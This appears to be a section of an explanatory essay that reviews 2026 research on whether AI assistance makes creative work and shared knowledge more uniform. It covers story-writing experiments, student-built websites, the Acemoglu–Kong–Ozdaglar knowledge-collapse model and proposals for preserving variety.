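In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) tested which part of writing a story people should keep doing themselves. Each story went through a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. They gave one kind of task to people and the rest to AI, then measured how much the final stories on the same topic differed from one another.

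| Who did the work | Diversity |
|---|---|
| People throughout | 0.53 |
| People revised, AI did the rest | 0.40 |
| A person planned, AI did the rest | 0.36 |
| A person wrote the draft, AI did the rest | 0.28 |
| People reviewed, AI did the rest | 0.21 |
| AI throughout | 0.19 |

Reviewers added little variety to the stories because the AI reviser used little of their advice. Stories planned by humans and stories written by humans were about equally diverse as first drafts, but AI revision removed more of the variety from the human-written ones. AI revisers tended to reword or elaborate on existing material, while people more often cut or changed parts of the plot.

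Readers rated the all-AI stories as more creative than the all-human ones, at 5.10 versus 4.35 on a seven-point scale. Having humans do the planning seems the best compromise, since it added variety with no detectable loss of creativity. But even the best single human role recovered only part of the variety of an all-human process. The AI was also an old model, GPT-4 Turbo.

These results give mixed support to the popular advice to let people supply the ideas and AI refine them. Dong and Yakura found that AI ideas narrowed the pool of metaphors and AI refinement largely did not, which supports the advice. But Nguyen and colleagues found that answers were more varied when AI supplied the ideas and people wrote the answers than when people supplied the ideas and AI did the writing.

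Part of the conflict may come from how much the AI was allowed to write. In the metaphor experiment, the refining AI worked mainly on the explanations, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' AI turned brief human ideas into whole answers. Their measure compared the full text, so a standard AI prose style would lower the variety score even if the underlying ideas stayed different. Scoring plots and wording separately would show how much of the lost variety was in the ideas.

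### Seventy-three websites

People may also fail to notice that their work is converging. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) studied websites that 73 graduate students made for real businesses as varied as taco trucks, a veterinary clinic and a Ugandan consultancy. The students made the sites mostly by describing what they wanted to an AI tool called Lovable. Their grades depended partly on original design that avoided "generic AI aesthetics".

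Boussioux and colleagues estimate that the sites had about as much visual variety as 12 completely different designs. The two most similar sites belonged to unrelated IT consultancies, and half of all the sites used the same typeface, Inter. The study doesn't show that AI caused the similarity, because it has no comparison group of sites made without AI. Small-business websites resembled each other before AI, and the students had attended the same lectures.

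Its recordings give more evidence about why nobody corrected the problem. Nine students thought aloud as they worked, and only 3.4% of their 440 spoken judgments concerned originality. In a survey of 58 students, those with more typical sites were about as satisfied as those with unusual ones. This fits Doshi and Hauser's experiment, where writers with access to AI did not rate their own stories as more or less novel than writers without it did. A student can tell that a page looks good but can't compare it with the other 72, so rewarding originality may not be enough on its own.

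### After people stop using AI

Commissioning unassisted work may not restore variety, because people's work may remain similar after they stop using AI. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yiyong Zhou and others, *Creative Scar without Generative AI*, as evidence of this lasting similarity. Its subtitle summarizes the result as "Individual Creativity Fails to Sustain while Homogeneity Keeps Climbing".

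*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (Mikeda, 2026) describes a four-month study in which people who had relied on AI performed worse than the control group after losing access to it. This result concerns performance, and people can get worse at a task without becoming more alike. A good test of whether variety survives AI use would measure a group's variety before, during and several months after using AI, and compare it with that of a group that never used AI.

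### How shared knowledge could run down

AI use could also reduce what people contribute to one another over generations. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, set out a mathematical model of how this could happen:

1. A good decision takes both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own case. An investor has to understand bonds, and also how much risk the household can bear.
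2. People learn both at once. They benefit directly from what they learn about their own case, while the general part adds a little to what everyone knows.
3. Accurate AI advice about the particular case removes much of the motive to learn.
4. The supply of new general knowledge shrinks, while the old knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.
5. With less general knowledge to apply, learning about one's own case becomes less useful, so people learn even less.

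The stock of general knowledge in the model is the precision with which people know a changing fact about the world. It follows the rule

1 ÷ next stock = 1 ÷ (stock + new learning) + drift,

where drift measures how fast the world changes. If drift is 0.1 and each generation adds 5 units of learning, a stock of 5 stays at 5. If each generation adds only 1 unit, the stock settles at 2.7. If learning stops, the stock falls to 1 after eight generations, even though nobody has forgotten anything.

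Whether knowledge can vanish altogether depends on how strongly people respond to the reward for learning. When the stock of knowledge is small, a tenfold fall in it cuts the learning needed to maintain it to about a hundredth. The reward for learning falls only with the square root of the stock, to about a third. If a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by about 2%, effort falls to a tenth, which is more than enough to rebuild the stock. If a 1% fall cuts effort by about 6%, effort falls to a thousandth, which is too little to maintain the remaining knowledge, and it is eventually lost.

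If the response is less than 4% for each 1%, better AI advice reduces shared knowledge gradually. If it is more than 4%, shared knowledge falls to zero in any society that starts with too little of it, and in every society once AI advice passes a certain accuracy. The remedy in the model is for a regulator to withhold AI advice until shared knowledge recovers, then cap the advice's accuracy.

A response above 4% is a demanding condition, because it means that a 10% fall in the reward would cut effort by more than a third. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate whether real learners react so strongly. Their basic model assumes that AI adds no general knowledge. In an extension where AI does add some, the stock of general knowledge never reaches zero, although more accurate advice still lowers it. The extension fits mathematics better than the basic model does, because AI now proves major theorems.

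AI can also encourage learning. In a mathematics experiment in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), people who practised with an AI tutor later answered 59% of questions correctly without help, compared with 42% for people who practised without feedback. The tutor gave hints rather than answers, whereas the AI in the model gives a recommendation.

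The model is about how much people know, but the exploration argument is about how varied their ideas are. The model applies to that argument only if people also produce unusual ideas as a by-product of working through their own problems. If they do, AI users could use up a supply of ideas that none of them has a reason to replenish, much as a good AI model drives away original creators in the curse of precision.

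### Robbins's grandmothers

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the humanities scholar Hollis Robbins objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who make one decision and are then replaced, whereas real generations overlap. She draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes's research on grandmothers, who are past childbearing age but help their families survive. Robbins argues that older experts similarly help knowledge survive because they teach and correct others for reasons that AI advice doesn't remove, so shared knowledge would not fall to zero.

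Her point holds mathematically, because any steady contribution that doesn't depend on novices' effort rules out a complete collapse. In the numerical example, if older experts add 0.1 units per generation (2% of the original learning) and nobody else adds anything, the stock settles at 0.95, almost a fifth of its original level.

However, if young people stop learning for themselves, eventually nobody will be able to replace today's experts. Robbins recommends creating jobs for senior practitioners who check AI output and correct the knowledge behind it. Those jobs would pay people for long experience, whether or not their ideas were unusual.

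### Who would pay to keep people different?

Supplying their own ideas or a full draft takes writers time. In Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment, people who wrote a draft and let AI finish it got better results than people who edited an AI draft, but took about as long as people working alone. A writer paid for quality might accept that, but one paid by the piece would be better off editing AI's draft. A client who wants variety would therefore have to pay for the extra hours.

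Working with AI in one's own language, as the people who produced Dong and Yakura's most varied pools did, is probably cheaper. AI can translate the result at little cost, and many people find it easier to think in their first language, so they may not need to be paid to work this way. This does not help variety among people who already work in their first language.

Using several assistants might also help preserve variety. In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues had 247 people write short essays alone, with either Claude or ChatGPT, or with both in different roles. The average similarity between writers' ideas was 0.735 alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two, though the difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance. Both kinds of help improved the essays. Writers found two assistants less helpful than one and more often felt overwhelmed or confused, so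 few would choose a second one just to keep the group's ideas varied.

Developers could add variety at almost no cost, and without burdening users, by giving each user a different AI persona. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment with plots from ten different AI personas, and the resulting stories were as diverse as those of people working alone. So homogenization depends partly on everyone getting suggestions from the same source. But the added variety would come from the AI, which weakens the case for paying people to supply it.

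A buyer who wants the whole pool, such as the editor of an anthology, has the clearest reason to pay for variety. In Ana and Ben's case, a $6 bonus for unassisted work would outweigh the $5 that each gains from using AI. The two bonuses would cost $12 and raise what readers pay for the two stories from $180 to $200. But the editor would have to know who had worked without AI. Kumar and colleagues had to exclude about 41% of the participants they recruited for the essay experiment, and they suspect that many were automated. An editor could avoid this problem by paying for stories that differ from the rest of the pool, whoever wrote them. But then the easiest way to earn the bonus might be to have an AI write with an unusual persona.
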